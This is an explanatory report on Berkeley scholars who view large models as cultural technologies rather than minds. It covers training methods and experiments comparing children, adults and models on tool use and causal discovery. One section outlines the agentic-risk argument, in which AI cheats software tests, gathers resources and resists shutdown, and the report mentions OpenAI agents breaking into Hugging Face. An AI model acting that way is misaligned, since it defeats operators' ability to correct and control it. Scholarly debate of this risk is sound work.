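# Berkeley scholars who see AI as a cultural technology or an engineering discipline, not an artificial mind

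## Who holds these views and what they argue against

Large models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, are statistical models that companies train on vast amounts of human-made text, images or other media. Researchers disagree about what sort of thing they are. Some treat a chatbot as something like a person, or the early form of one, with an artificial mind that understands, decides and may one day act for its own purposes. Others treat it as something like a library, which gives people access to what many others have written. The difference matters in practice because people fear different things from a mind than from a library, and would test and regulate the two differently.

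Two scholars who made their careers at the University of California, Berkeley, reject the comparison of AI to a person. Alison Gopnik, a psychologist, argues that large models are cultural technologies, which change how knowledge passes between people, as writing, print and libraries did. Michael I. Jordan, a computer scientist and statistician, argues that AI should become an engineering discipline concerned with whole systems of people, data and incentives, and that imitating a human mind is the wrong aim.

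### The people

Gopnik studies how children learn. According to her website, she is a professor of psychology and affiliate professor of philosophy at Berkeley, and she belongs to the Berkeley AI Research group. She helped to found the study of "theory of mind", which is how people come to understand that others have their own beliefs and wishes. She was also the first to apply Bayesian models to children's learning, describing a child as someone who revises probabilities as evidence comes in. She therefore judges the intelligence of machines by comparing them with a small child finding out how the world works.

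Two younger Berkeley researchers wrote the main psychological paper with Gopnik. Yiu, a postdoctoral scholar in Berkeley's psychology department and its AI research lab, compares causal reasoning in people and in models. In one current project, she trains models through repeated feedback in simulated environments to see whether they learn to use tools as children do. Eliza Kosoy did her doctoral work in cognitive science under Gopnik and, according to her career profile on The Org, was also a student researcher at Google DeepMind.

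Gopnik's other co-authors are Henry Farrell, a political scientist at Johns Hopkins University; Cosma Shalizi, a statistician at Carnegie Mellon University; and James Evans, a sociologist at the University of Chicago. With Gopnik, they widened the claim by arguing that large models are also social technologies, which, like markets and bureaucracies, coordinate many people by condensing information about them. Shalizi thinks he coined the word "Gopnikism" for the general outlook in late 2022 or early 2023.

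Jordan is now professor emeritus at Berkeley, though many pages still call him a professor there. According to Cerf (2026), in *Michael I. Jordan on AI*, an interview for the French newspaper Libération, he works full-time in Paris at Inria, France's national research institute for digital science, where he heads a chair in "markets and learning". In 2016 the journal Science named him the most influential computer scientist in the world, based on rankings from the search engine Semantic Scholar. Even so, he said in Machine Learning Street Talk's *Intelligence is collective, not artificial* (2026) that he has never thought of himself as an AI researcher. He trained in statistics and cognitive science, and much of his recent work borrows from economics. He has also worked closely with people who now disagree with him, including Geoffrey Hinton, one of the most prominent people warning of danger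 from AI. In 1991 they co-wrote, with two others, a paper on "mixtures of experts", a design in which several small networks split a task and a gating network chooses among them.

### How a large model is made

Much of the dispute is about how these systems are made. Engineers split an enormous collection of text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and fit a probability model to it. Given the opening of a passage, the model assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The probability it gives to the token that actually comes next is p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁). Training adjusts the model's internal numbers, often billions of them, to raise the sum of log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁) over the whole collection. Statisticians call this fitting by maximum likelihood.

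Under this score, a model does best by reproducing the distribution of the text it learned from, a point that Shalizi (2025) puts at the centre of his account in *On Feral Library Card Catalogs, or, Aware of All Internet Traditions*. Suppose, as an invented example, that after a certain phrase the next word is "mat" six times in ten and "floor" four times in ten. A model that gives those words probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 gets an average score of 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4, about −0.67. A model that gives them 0.9 and 0.1 gets about −0.98. The true frequencies give the highest possible average score, so training pushes the model towards them.

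The software produces text by drawing a next token from the model's probabilities, adding it to the passage and repeating. A user's prompt becomes the start of the passage, and the reply is a sample of what would plausibly follow. Most prompts have never appeared before in exactly the same words. The model can still respond to them because it has learned which different-looking passages to treat as alike, an averaging across similar cases that statisticians call smoothing.

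A model fresh from this stage continues text well but makes an unreliable assistant, because it may answer a question with more questions, as a page of exam problems would. Developers therefore add a stage called reinforcement learning from human feedback. In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and a training procedure adjusts it according to a score for the results. Here the actions are replies, and the score comes from people who rate them, usually through a second model trained to predict the ratings. Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, put the number of raters in the tens of thousands and regard their work as one more form of human judgement on which the systems depend. This stage changes the mathematics a little, because the model now aims at a version of its source text's distribution tilted by the raters' preferences.

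Recent systems go through a further stage of training, in which the score comes from the outcome of a task. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its R1 model of January 2025 largely in this way, using software to check the model's answers to mathematics problems against known solutions and to run its code against tests. This training strengthens whatever sequences of steps lead to correct results, whether or not anyone ever wrote them down. Farrell and colleagues mention models that write out chains of reasoning, but only to note that these too regularly start from a dialogue with a human user. Their article does not discuss learning from task results, the part of current practice that fits least easily with the picture of a library.

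Developers also connect models to tools. A person sets a task, such as finding out why a program crashes, and the model produces text that includes a command in an agreed format. Ordinary software recognises the command, runs it and adds the output to the text. The model then continues from the longer text, perhaps with another command, and the cycle repeats until the text includes a result. The model only predicts tokens at every step, but the software can change files, send messages and run programs by carrying out its commands.

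### Agents and the argument about risk

An agent is a system that pursues goals by acting on its surroundings and adjusting to what happens. A model that writes a single reply does little of this. The same model running in a loop, where it issues commands and receives their results, looks much more like an agent, at least from outside, because it responds to a failed command by trying something else.

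Farrell and colleagues reserve the term "intelligent agents" for beings that perceive and act on a changing world, build new models of it, revise those models as evidence accumulates and then form new goals. They write that people and other animals do this and that present machines fall far short, though they see no reason in principle why an artificial system could never do it. Shalizi likens the fear of runaway language models to nightmares about library card catalogues going feral. In his view, a language model lacks goals even in the modest sense in which a thermostat has one, and instructing it to "be an agent" only makes it produce the sort of text that would follow a description of an agent.

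This difference over a word matters because a well-known argument about the dangers of AI needs only the looser sense. It has four steps.

1. The system pursues goals. Its training or its instructions lead it to take actions that bring about some result, and to look for another route when one fails.
2. The goals are not quite what people want. Developers can reward only what they can measure, and a score for passing software tests rewards a program that cheats the tests as much as one that works.
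3. Gaining resources and avoiding shutdown help with most goals. Money, computing power and access to other machines are useful for almost any purpose, and a system achieves nothing after someone has switched it off.
4. The system is capable enough for this to matter. Operators can correct a feeble system with these tendencies, whereas a strong one might evade them.

The conclusion of the agentic-risk argument, as this report calls it, is that capable AI systems could act against human interests and resist correction. The computer scientist Steve Omohundro set out the reasoning about resources and shutdown in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), and the philosopher Nick Bostrom developed it in *Superintelligence* (2014). None of the argument's four steps requires a system to be conscious or malicious. Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics, and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing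 Award, are the best-known scientists now warning of an existential risk from AI.

Gopnik and her co-authors dispute the first step of the argument, that large models are the kind of thing that has goals. According to the John Templeton Foundation, she compares the usual story to the legend of the golem, a clay figure that comes to life and in many versions escapes its maker's control, and says that this is not "the story that actually captures what the current systems are doing". She prefers the folk tale of stone soup, in which villagers add their own vegetables to a stranger's pot and then marvel at the soup a stone can make. Jordan objects more to the whole framing. He told Cerf that superintelligence is a term from science fiction, and he blamed bad engineering practice after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models, in the summer of 2026.

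These scholars criticize AI enthusiasts as well as people who fear AI. Farrell and colleagues complain that both groups believe large models are on the way to artificial general intelligence, a machine with the general abilities of a human mind, and disagree only about whether the outcome will be good. According to HEC Paris, Jordan said at a conference in February 2025 that the race to build the biggest language model "is not feasible and is going to ruin us". In the abstract of his lecture *An Alternative View on AI*, he traced the problem to a habit of locating intelligence in "a single, autonomous agent" and treating social questions as secondary.

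Proponents of both views think AI matters. The literary scholar Ted Underwood compares the cultural-technology account with the better-known dismissal of language models as "parrots" and calls it the more positive of the two. Farrell and colleagues hold that comparing AI to print and markets raises their estimate of its possible impact, since both transformed whole societies. In a commencement speech at Berkeley, which the newspaper Prothom Alo printed in Bengali translation, Jordan (2026) warned graduates that many jobs would vanish or change within a decade, that inequality would grow and that democracy would come under pressure.

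### The main texts

The two arguments grew up separately, over about eight years.

- Spring 2018: Jordan publishes *Artificial Intelligence: The Revolution Hasn't Happened Yet* on the blogging site Medium. Wright (2018), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a notice for the Computing Community Consortium, commends it to computer scientists that May, and the Harvard Data Science Review carries it in 2019.
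- July 2022: Gopnik sets out the comparison with libraries and print for general readers in a Wall Street Journal essay, *What AI Still Doesn't Know How to Do*. This is a few months before the release of ChatGPT.
- October 2023: Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik publish *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation* online in Perspectives on Psychological Science; the print version follows in 2024.
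- March 2025: Farrell, Gopnik, Shalizi and Evans publish their article in Science, with equal credit to all four. A few weeks earlier Willison (2025), a programmer with a widely read weblog, had quoted a compact version of the claim from Gopnik's *Stone Soup AI*.
- July 2025: Jordan publishes *A Collectivist, Economic Perspective on AI*, which gives his position its name, the collectivist view: intelligence lies as much in interacting groups and markets as in any single person or machine.
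- May 2026: Farrell and Shalizi (2026), in *AI as Social Technology*, extend the Science article. Compact's *Reification and the Consciousness of the Tech Bro*, an essay on their paper, singles out the charge that it is "a category error" to see large models as self-motivated agents in the making.
- July 2026: Gopnik restates her case through three stories, of a golem, a pot of stone soup and a digital child, in The Humanist Review's *What Children Can Do and AI Can't* (2026).
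- October and November 2026: Jordan responds to the year's alarms in the interview with Cerf, and then talks to Schrepel, in *Michael I. Jordan on AI's Knowledge Problem*, a podcast in which he complains that language models have no error bars and sound equally certain about everything.

Gopnik argues that large models belong with writing, print and libraries, not with minds. Jordan focuses on what the field should build, and wants engineers to design systems in which people, data and incentives work together, whatever the models inside them turn out to be.

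## Gopnik's case that large models pass on knowledge and do not seek it

People learn most of what they know from other people, through talk, teaching, books and imitation. They discover a smaller part for themselves by watching the world and acting on it. Gopnik draws on this difference to argue that a large model is a powerful way to pass knowledge from some people to others, but does not discover anything about the world.

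Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik (2023), in *Transmission Versus Truth, Imitation Versus Innovation*, give the fullest version of the argument. It has four steps.

1. Culture advances through a combination of imitation, which spreads existing knowledge and skills, and innovation, which produces new ones.
2. Innovation depends on truth-seeking. People reconstruct how the world works from the evidence they get, and change the reconstruction when new evidence contradicts it.
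3. Training a model to predict text rewards a close match with what people have written. Nothing in the training compares the text with the world.
4. Large models therefore belong with writing, print and libraries as technologies of transmission. They may help people to innovate, but they are not innovators themselves.

The claims about culture and learning draw on decades of work in anthropology and child psychology. The claim about training describes engineering methods used in 2023, and most of the later objections concern that claim.

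### Imitation and innovation

Imitation saves effort, since a child who copies how her mother uses a can opener benefits from the invention without having to make it herself. But somebody had to invent the can opener, and if everyone only copied, skills would never improve or adapt to new circumstances. In *Tradition and invention*, Jagiello, Heyes and Whitehouse also start from the premise that cultures need new variants as well as faithful copying, which preserves what people have accumulated.

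Yiu and colleagues accept that copying can yield new things. Several editors can shape a Wikipedia entry that none of them could have written alone. Someone who knows that a two-foot ladder reaches one shelf can infer that a taller ladder will reach a higher one. They describe imitation as interpolation, which applies existing knowledge within the range of cases it already covers. Striking innovations require extrapolation, which means drawing conclusions that go beyond the information people already have.

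This distinction matters because it means that a new sentence or program does not count as innovation merely because nobody has produced it before. It is also hard to apply. Taken literally, the inference about the taller ladder goes beyond the heights the person has seen, yet the authors treat it as simple generalization. They give no measure of how different a new problem must be from old ones before solving it counts as extrapolation.

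Gopnik's favourite cases come from small children. In *Children, Creativity, and the Real Key to Intelligence*, an October 2022 column for the Association for Psychological Science, she describes a four-year-old who noticed the clock on Berkeley's bell tower and wondered why it was so high. After a few minutes he decided that "they" had put it there so that children could not reach it and break it. He was almost certainly wrong, but he had noticed something odd and worked out a cause from what he understood about clocks, children and the worries of adults. Gopnik then puts the same question to a language model.

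### The inverse problem

In *Alison Gopnik on Childhood Learning, AI as a Cultural Technology* (2025), an interview with the economist Tyler Cowen for Conversations with Tyler, Gopnik says that people receive only photons at the back of the eye and disturbances of the air at the ear. From this thin evidence, children learn about objects and other people, and scientists learn about quarks.

A video-game engine has the comparatively easy task of calculating a picture from a description of a room. Vision has to work backwards from the picture to the room, which is harder because many different rooms could produce the same picture. Researchers call this an inverse problem. Yiu and colleagues extend the term to learning about causes, where the learner sees a pattern of events and has to work out what produced it.

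Gopnik describes this learning with Bayes' rule, which is P(h | d) ∝ P(d | h) × P(h). The probability of a hypothesis h after seeing data d is proportional to how well h predicted the data, multiplied by how probable h was beforehand. In an invented example, someone notices that a storm follows whenever a barometer's needle drops. The needle might cause storms, or low air pressure might both move the needle and bring the storm. Years of such observations would fit either theory.

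Pushing the needle down by hand tests the two theories. If the needle causes storms, one should follow with a probability of, say, 0.9. If air pressure causes them, the probability stays at its everyday level of, say, 0.1. Someone who gave each theory a probability of 0.5 and then sees no storm should lower the probability of the needle theory to 0.5 × 0.1 / (0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.9) = 0.1. The person's own action produced this evidence, which did not depend on what anyone had written about barometers.

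Gopnik considers such actions very important. She told Cowen that people respond to a surprise by doing something to explain or reproduce it, and that this is what changes their theories. She has a video of her two-year-old son with a spoon and a whole avocado. He bangs the avocado, picks it up and turns it over, and gets almost none of it into his mouth, which she sees as experimenting. She compares young children to simulated annealing, a computer search method that first tries wildly different solutions and then makes small improvements.

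Gopnik's doubts about large models are part of an older dispute about how children learn. Plato and, in modern times, the linguist Noam Chomsky held that people know so much from so little evidence because much of the structure of their knowledge is innate. Others have held that what looks like abstract structure is only statistics over a great deal of data, and Gopnik puts today's deep learning in this camp. She disagrees with both views and follows the Swiss psychologist Jean Piaget, who thought that children construct a picture of the world and rebuild it as they gain experience.

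### Overimitation

Legare and Nielsen (2015), in *Imitation and Innovation*, describe how children sometimes copy actions that do nothing to achieve the goal, which psychologists call overimitation. For example, a child might see an adult tap a box three times before opening it and tap it too, although the tapping has no effect on the lid. Flynn (2022) reviews experiments in which children learned to open puzzle containers, known as artificial fruits, and copied the methods they had seen, including the useless actions.

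Overimitation has advantages. Someone learning to prepare a plant that is poisonous when raw cannot easily tell which of ten steps removes the poison, so it is safest to copy all ten. Yiu and colleagues accept that overimitation may make the transmission of complex actions more faithful and efficient. Its drawback is that the copied routine does not rest on an understanding of causes that new evidence could correct. A cook who does not know why the plant must be soaked cannot adjust the soaking for a different plant.

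Overimitation matters to the argument about AI because it shows that faithful transmission and truth-seeking can conflict in the same learner, so they cannot be a single ability. A learner can also copy something accurately without understanding why it works, so fluent and correct text is weak evidence that a system understands its subject.

Children tend to imitate selectively, leaving out an adult's apparent mistakes and failed attempts and reproducing what the adult was trying to do. Psychologists still disagree about how much childhood imitation is plain transmission and how much depends on understanding goals. Yiu and colleagues regard a model's imitation as mapping one pattern to another, but they leave open whether large models might also imitate selectively.

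Yiu, Kosoy and Gopnik changed their wording on this point in 2023. In their May preprint, *Imitation versus Innovation*, they called the systems skilled imitators, "like children". In the article published that October, they described the systems as allowing skilled imitation. The new wording means that the people using the software do the imitating, which fits better with a comparison to print.

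### Why the authors object to "hallucination"

When a chatbot produces a false statement, such as a reference to a book that does not exist, people often say it hallucinates. Yiu and colleagues call this well-known problem "badly posed" because they think a language model never had the ability to tell real things from unreal ones, which a hallucinating person temporarily loses. In their view, the model produces true and false statements by the same process.

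Training a model to predict text favours the frequencies found in that text. Suppose a certain phrase precedes the wrong date seven times in ten. The model should then give that date a probability of 0.7, which is not an error by the standard of its training.

The authors also point out that a model's output probabilities don't distinguish between two kinds of uncertainty. A model might give "heads" a probability of 0.5 in a story about a coin toss, where no amount of extra data would help. It might also give 0.5 to each of two possible birthplaces of a minor poet, where one more document could settle the matter. Statisticians call the first kind of uncertainty aleatoric and the second epistemic.

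A paper the authors cite is partial evidence against their view. In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) trained models to estimate whether they would answer a question correctly. The estimates were good on familiar kinds of question and less reliable on new kinds. So a model can contain some information about which questions it is likely to get right, even though prediction does not directly reward this. The claim that language models do not discriminate at all is too strong.

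Gopnik argued to Cowen that models still hallucinate because their objective is to produce something people will like, whereas even a baby's learning aims at truth. Cowen replied that hallucination rates were "plummeting" and that GPT-5 would outperform a very good lawyer on a typical query. Gopnik asked him, "Who knows more, you or the UC Berkeley library?" She said a legal code holds more law than any lawyer, yet nobody thinks of the code as a lawyer. This is a good reply to the claim that high scores show a mind, but it does not explain why the errors have become rarer.

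### Robots and learning by trial

The authors object to how large models learn, and in the published article, though not in the preprint, they say that some other AI systems come closer to truth-seeking. Their main example is model-based reinforcement learning, in which a system plans with a "model", a component that predicts what will happen after each possible action. A warehouse robot might predict that a push will move a box ten centimetres, observe that the box moves four, and solve a small inverse problem by raising its estimate of the friction.

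Yiu and colleagues write that such robots make contact with an external world, change their models as a result and can then act in new ways, though still within narrow limits. They also tried two standard reinforcement-learning programs on one of their causal-learning tasks for children and found the programs extremely limited compared with children. In 2025 Gopnik still saw a giant gap between language models and robotics. She told Cowen that she liked the joke that ChatGPT is the revenge of Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher linked with the idea that there is nothing outside the text, because the software turns text into more text "without ever quite making that contact with an external reality".

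### The golem and the stone soup

Gopnik uses two folk tales to make the same argument to general audiences. In an article for Scientific American, Gopnik (2017) traced the strong feelings about AI to a fear of the almost human, which she found in the golem, Frankenstein's monster and Ava, the robot in the film *Ex Machina*. In *The Golem vs. Stone Soup*, an invited talk at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS, Gopnik (2024) contrasted the golem legend with the story of stone soup.

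The golem legend leads people to look for a will in machines. According to the John Templeton Foundation, Gopnik told an audience of film-makers and scientists in Los Angeles that people imagine "a smarter nerd than the smart nerds in Silicon Valley" who will therefore take over the world.

In the soup story, the stones stand for the software, and the carrots, onions and chicken that the villagers add stand for the text and images that millions of people have made. Other people contribute later by labelling data, refining prompts and rating replies. Yiu and colleagues suggest that training on human ratings may itself be a form of cultural transmission. They add that outsiders know little about what feedback the systems receive, and that this feedback may only remove the most obvious mistakes.

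Gopnik sees value in the soup, because by combining their food the villagers get something "different and richer" than any household could have cooked. She tells the story to make a point about who deserves credit for it, and one of the measures she wants is a share of the economic benefits for the creators whose work trains AI systems.

The soup tale explains why a model contains so much, but it doesn't help settle what happens to that material during training. It also doesn't account for models that run commands on a computer.

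The Humanist Review, a new journal, published Gopnik's latest version of this argument in July 2026. Intelligence Squared's *What Should Humanity Want From AI?*, the notice for the launch event, states that Microsoft AI commissioned the journal. magCulture's *The Humanist Review of AI* adds that Microsoft AI funds it and that its publisher is Mustafa Suleyman, Microsoft AI's chief executive. A company that sells large models has thus paid to bring her account of what they cannot do to general readers, though this has no bearing on whether the account is right.

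### Can predicting text produce a model of the world?

The two sides agree on some points. Yiu and colleagues accept that patterns in text may be enough to learn complex grammar without knowledge of the outside world. *Symbols and grounding in large language models* reports little disagreement that language models are good models of the predictive part of human language processing, and growing agreement about grammar. The remaining dispute is about meaning. The article also acknowledges that children do not learn by reading the internet repeatedly.

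One common objection to Gopnik's view is that "just predicting the next token" describes a system's task but not what the system must contain to do it well. According to one reader's summary, a post on the blog Astral Codex Ten makes this point about intelligence, consciousness and world models. For example, a system can predict the tide tables or game moves in its training text from memory, but it predicts new ones better if it contains something equivalent to the process that produced them.

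Kenneth Li and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, tested this with the board game Othello. They trained a network on lists of moves, without the rules or a picture of the board, and it learned to predict legal moves almost every time. They then trained a small separate program, called a probe, which could recover from the network's internal numbers which discs lay on which squares. When the researchers altered those numbers to match a different position, the network predicted moves that were legal in that position. The network therefore contained a representation of the board and used it to predict moves.

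Results are more mixed outside board games. Keyon Vafa and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, trained networks on turn-by-turn taxi routes in New York City. The networks' directions were nearly always valid, but the street map that the researchers reconstructed from the networks' output included streets that do not exist. The networks also did much worse when the researchers forced small detours, which a driver with an accurate mental map could handle.

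These experiments refute the strongest reading of Gopnik's claim, that prediction can never produce a model of the world, but they do not refute a weaker one. The Othello network learned to represent the board from records of play, but it did not choose its training games and could not have discovered if the records were false. The taxi networks show that a network can predict well with an inaccurate map, which is close to what Gopnik means when she separates accurate transmission from understanding.

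Others question whether human and machine thinking differ as deeply as they seem to. Two French cognitive scientists have suggested that one kind of mental module could perform both quick intuition and deliberate reasoning. Antikythera's *Generality*, a chapter from a book on the nature of intelligence, proposes that the Transformer, the network design behind today's language models, is such a module. Cuskley, Woods and Flaherty (2024), in *The Limitations of Large Language Models for Understanding Human Language and Cognition*, side more with Gopnik. They argue that any likeness between human language and a model's output is purely functional, because people arrive at similar surface results through rich, interactive experience and models through vastly greater quantities of text.

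### Does training on checked results supply the correction?

Cowen complained that Gopnik's recent writing ignored reasoning models, which developers train to work through a problem in many steps. She answered that they work the same way as other models. In her account, they learn the statistical pattern of the steps from the many examples on the web of people solving mathematics problems, then apply it elsewhere. She compared this to a child who has learned the formula for multiplication, and said that the models were often bad at basic arithmetic. Her criticism of their arithmetic was already becoming outdated, since three months earlier experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

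Her answer describes training by prediction well, but it misses what is new in the later stage, which scores the model on the outcome of a task. That stage raises the share of the model's own answers that pass a check, and human text is not part of this objective. If a method fails the check, training makes the model less likely to use it, however often people have written it down.

This is correction from outside the text, and Yiu and colleagues assumed in 2023 that there was none. They wrote that nothing in the training of language models serves the purposes of perception, causal inference or theory formation. That fairly described the systems they tested, but it no longer fits all current practice.

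The correction is narrow, however. It works best where software can easily check an answer, and people usually supply both the problems and the tests, which may miss wrong answers. A child with an avocado learns from the avocado itself, including things no adult thought to ask about. This training also doesn't require the system to build an explicit model of how its actions change the world, the feature that led Yiu and colleagues to place some robots nearer to truth-seeking.

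Cowen also said that he could write an economics problem no one had ever seen, and that GPT-5 would solve it better than most human economists. Gopnik asked whether the model would reach a new insight about economics or only use apparatus that economists already had. Her reply again depends on the distinction between interpolation and extrapolation, and nobody has said exactly where the line between them falls. She did not claim certainty, saying "We'll actually see what happens."

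### Can a cultural technology also be an agent?

Yiu and colleagues write that treating large models as individual agents is the wrong framing, but later in the same article they say their experiments are not meant to decide whether the models are intelligent agents. These statements are consistent only if "cultural technology" is a useful way of looking at the systems, not a claim about everything they can do.

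A cultural technology can also be an agent, because the first term describes a role in passing on knowledge and the second describes a way of operating. A schoolteacher passes on knowledge and also acts, as does the child who taps the box before opening it to get the prize. The two seem opposed if we think of books and library catalogues, which do nothing between one reader and the next. But The Yale Review's *What Was AI?* describes the newer AI agents as tools that can take a task, go off and work on it with other AI systems, or draft code. Such a system acts, even though most of the knowledge it uses comes from other people's writing.

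Gopnik has a more demanding kind of agent in mind. She told Cowen that a kitten is a genuinely intelligent agent but will probably not change the world much, whereas print changed it radically. Unlike a printed book, a kitten can explore its surroundings and learn from what happens, and she has said that a machine able to do this by itself would change her mind. An AI agent does part of this when it runs a command, receives an error and tries something else, but it works mostly inside computers and what it learns usually lasts only as long as the task.

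## Tests of whether models can discover something new

Gopnik argues that large models pass on knowledge but do not seek it. If she is right, they should do well on questions that people have already answered in writing, and badly on problems that require finding a new use for an object or discovering an unfamiliar cause. Young children should do well on both. Her group at Berkeley has tested this with household objects, a toy machine and pictures. The results from 2023 mostly fit these predictions, but some from 2026, including her own group's, fit them less well.

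### Drawing a circle without a compass

Yiu and colleagues asked children, adults and five language models to choose an object for a job when the usual tool was missing. One problem was to draw a circle without a compass, using a ruler, a teapot or a stove. People associate rulers with compasses, but a ruler is little help in drawing a circle. A teapot looks nothing like a compass, but it has a round bottom to trace. The stove was an irrelevant option.

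A second question asked which of the same objects went best with the compass, and the expected answer was the ruler. The paper treats this as a test of imitation, because it draws on associations that people already have, and the circle problem as a test of innovation.

The 42 children, aged 3 to 7, watched animations of the problems, and 30 adults also took part. The models received the problems as text. The order of the options sometimes changed a model's answer, so the researchers gave each model every problem in all six possible orders and averaged the results.

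| | Chose the object that goes with the usual tool | Chose the object that does the job |
|---|---|---|
| Adults | 84.9% | 95.7% |
| Children | 88.4% | 85.2% |
| GPT-4 | 83.3% | 75.9% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 73.1% | 58.9% |
| Claude | 69.9% | 58.2% |
| FLAN-T5 | 74.8% | 45.7% |
| text-davinci-003 | 59.9% | 8.9% |

Random guessing would be right a third of the time. The OpenAI model text-davinci-003 did far worse than that on the second task, so its errors were systematic. The models reportedly tended to pick the ruler again when the job was to draw the circle.

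Every model did worse at finding new uses than at matching, by 7 points for GPT-4 and by 51 for text-davinci-003. The children's two scores were only 3 points apart, and the adults did 11 points better at finding new uses than at matching. We would expect this pattern if Gopnik is right.

The evidence that children beat GPT-4, the best model, on new uses is weaker than the evidence that adults did. The children scored 9.3 points higher. The standard errors, which measure how much each score might vary by chance, are 3.17 for the children and 4.27 for GPT-4, so the standard error of the gap is √(3.17² + 4.27²) ≈ 5.3. The gap is therefore about 1.7 standard errors, a little short of the two that researchers usually look for. The gap between the adults and GPT-4 is 4.5 standard errors.

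The samples were small, Yiu and colleagues described the study as ongoing, and all the models date from 2023 or earlier. In the May 2023 preprint, which did not include GPT-4, they called the models "much less capable" than adults and children at this task. By October they had added GPT-4 and dropped the word "much".

The preprint also included a test of DALL-E 2, OpenAI's image generator. The model drew people using ordinary tools fairly well, but when the caption named an unusual tool for the job, it could not fit the objects together in a way that would work.

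The tool test measures whether children and models can recognize that a teapot would work. This is narrower than invention, because the experimenters had already thought of the teapot and put it among the options. People have also long traced around cups and plates, and some of them have surely written about it. A model could therefore pass by relying on existing text, so failure on this test is more informative than success.

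The public claims went further than these data. In *Artificial Intelligence Systems Excel at Imitation, but Not Innovation*, an Association for Psychological Science news item about the article, Yiu said that AI can help transmit what people already know "but it is not an innovator". The scores support only the narrower claim that the language models of 2023 were worse than adults at spotting new uses for familiar things, and that most of them were also worse than children.

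### The blicket detector

Gopnik's other main test uses a machine that children have never seen. In 2000 she and the psychologist David Sobel introduced the blicket detector, a box that lights up and plays music when someone puts certain blocks on it. The child has to find out which blocks are "blickets", a made-up word for the ones that work.

The machine can follow two kinds of rule. Under an OR rule, any one blicket sets it off. Under an AND rule, it needs all the blickets at once. Psychologists use the term "overhypothesis" for a general belief about which kind of rule applies. This belief affects how someone interprets a block that does nothing by itself. Under an OR rule, the block cannot be a blicket, but under an AND rule, it might be one that works only with other blickets.

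Kosoy, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Causal Overhypotheses through Exploration in Children and Computational Models*, counted eleven explanations a child could choose from when there are three blocks. An OR machine allows seven: any one block, any pair, or all three. An AND machine adds only four, the three pairs and the full set, because an AND rule with a single blicket works exactly like an OR rule.

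The researchers built the detector as a program in which a child can add a block, remove one or press a button to check the result. In another paper from the group, *Towards Understanding How Machines Can Learn Causal Overhypotheses* (2022), Kosoy, Chan and colleagues gave software agents the same actions so that children and agents could face an identical problem. The children explored in many ways. According to Yiu and colleagues, even four-year-olds worked out which blocks were blickets. Children learned new overhypotheses from a handful of observations and applied them to new situations.

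Children can be better than adults at inferring unusual causal rules. In earlier experiments, preschoolers readily inferred an AND rule when the evidence supported it, while adults tended to assume an OR rule. Gopnik's explanation is that adults have seen many things with a single cause, so they have stronger prior beliefs and need more evidence to accept an unusual rule.

To test language models, Yiu and colleagues described the children's results in words, for example that the blue block and the red block together had lit the machine. They then asked whether the red block was a blicket. The models, which included ChatGPT and Google's PaLM and LaMDA, did not arrive at the right overhypotheses. In *Comparing Machines and Children* (2023), Kosoy, Reagan and colleagues also gave LaMDA classic experiments from child psychology, and it scored poorly on the blicket tasks.

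Some of the models cited the researchers' own published articles on blickets as the source of their answers. Once an experiment is described on the internet, companies may train models on the description, and the test is no longer new. The description would give a model the two kinds of rule that the children had to discover. This makes any later success harder to interpret, and it makes the failures of 2023 more striking, since some of those models apparently had text about the task to draw on.

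The comparison was also uneven, because the children chose which blocks to try and watched what happened, while the models received a written record of tests someone else had chosen. A later experiment with adults suggests that this difference matters a great deal.

### Models that choose their own tests

Starting in 2025, researchers let language models run the experiment themselves. The model names the blocks to put on the machine, ordinary software reports whether it lights up, and this repeats until the model gives an answer. *Separable Pathways for Causal Reasoning* (2026) summarizes an early result, apparently from GX-Chen and colleagues, whose 2025 paper compared the causal reasoning of language agents with that of people. The agents reliably found OR rules but failed on AND rules, which made them more like adults than young children.

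Samiei, a computer scientist at the Mila institute in Montreal, worked with Yiu, Gopnik and others on *Human Adults and LLMs as Scientists* (2026), which tested both people and models. They renamed the blickets "nexioms" so that knowledge of earlier studies would help less. Each machine had four objects, two of which were nexioms. A learner had to identify exactly those two and say whether the rule was AND or OR.

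The 306 adults formed three equal groups. People in the first chose their own tests and saw the results. Those in the second watched the tests and results of someone in the first group. Those in the third proposed tests but saw the results of another person's tests instead. On the AND machines, 69% of the first group identified the right objects, compared with 45% of the second and 12% of the third. People learned best when they both chose the tests and saw the results.

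Adults who only saw someone else's tests did much worse. This supports Gopnik's emphasis on action but weakens the 2023 comparison, because the language models had also only seen someone else's tests. That doesn't fully explain the models' poor results, because preschoolers had inferred AND rules in experiments where they too only watched.

Samiei and colleagues then gave six models the same freedom to choose tests. The table shows how often adults and models got both the objects and the rule right.

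| | AND machines | OR machines |
|---|---|---|
| Adults choosing their own tests | 34 of 51 (67%) | 48 of 51 (94%) |
| GPT-5 | 22 of 24 (92%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| GPT-5 mini | 15 of 24 (63%) | 23 of 24 (96%) |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 10 of 24 (42%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |
| DeepSeek Reasoner | 8 of 24 (33%) | 24 of 24 (100%) |
| o4-mini | 6 of 24 (25%) | 18 of 24 (75%) |
| DeepSeek Chat | 1 of 24 (4%) | 11 of 24 (46%) |

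The study measures how well a learner explores by how many explanations each test eliminates. Four objects give 16 possible sets of nexioms, and two possible rules double this to 32 explanations. A test that reduces the number of possible explanations from N to M gains log₂(N/M) bits of information. Halving the number gains one bit, so narrowing 32 explanations to one takes five bits.

AND machines are harder to work out than OR machines. Suppose objects 1 and 2 are the nexioms, and a learner tries each of the four objects alone. Only objects 1 and 2 light an OR machine, so the learner has the answer. But none of the four lights an AND machine, so the learner knows only that it needs a combination, and six pairs, four triples and the full set are still possible. Choosing among these eleven explanations takes at least four more tests in the worst case, because each test has only two outcomes.

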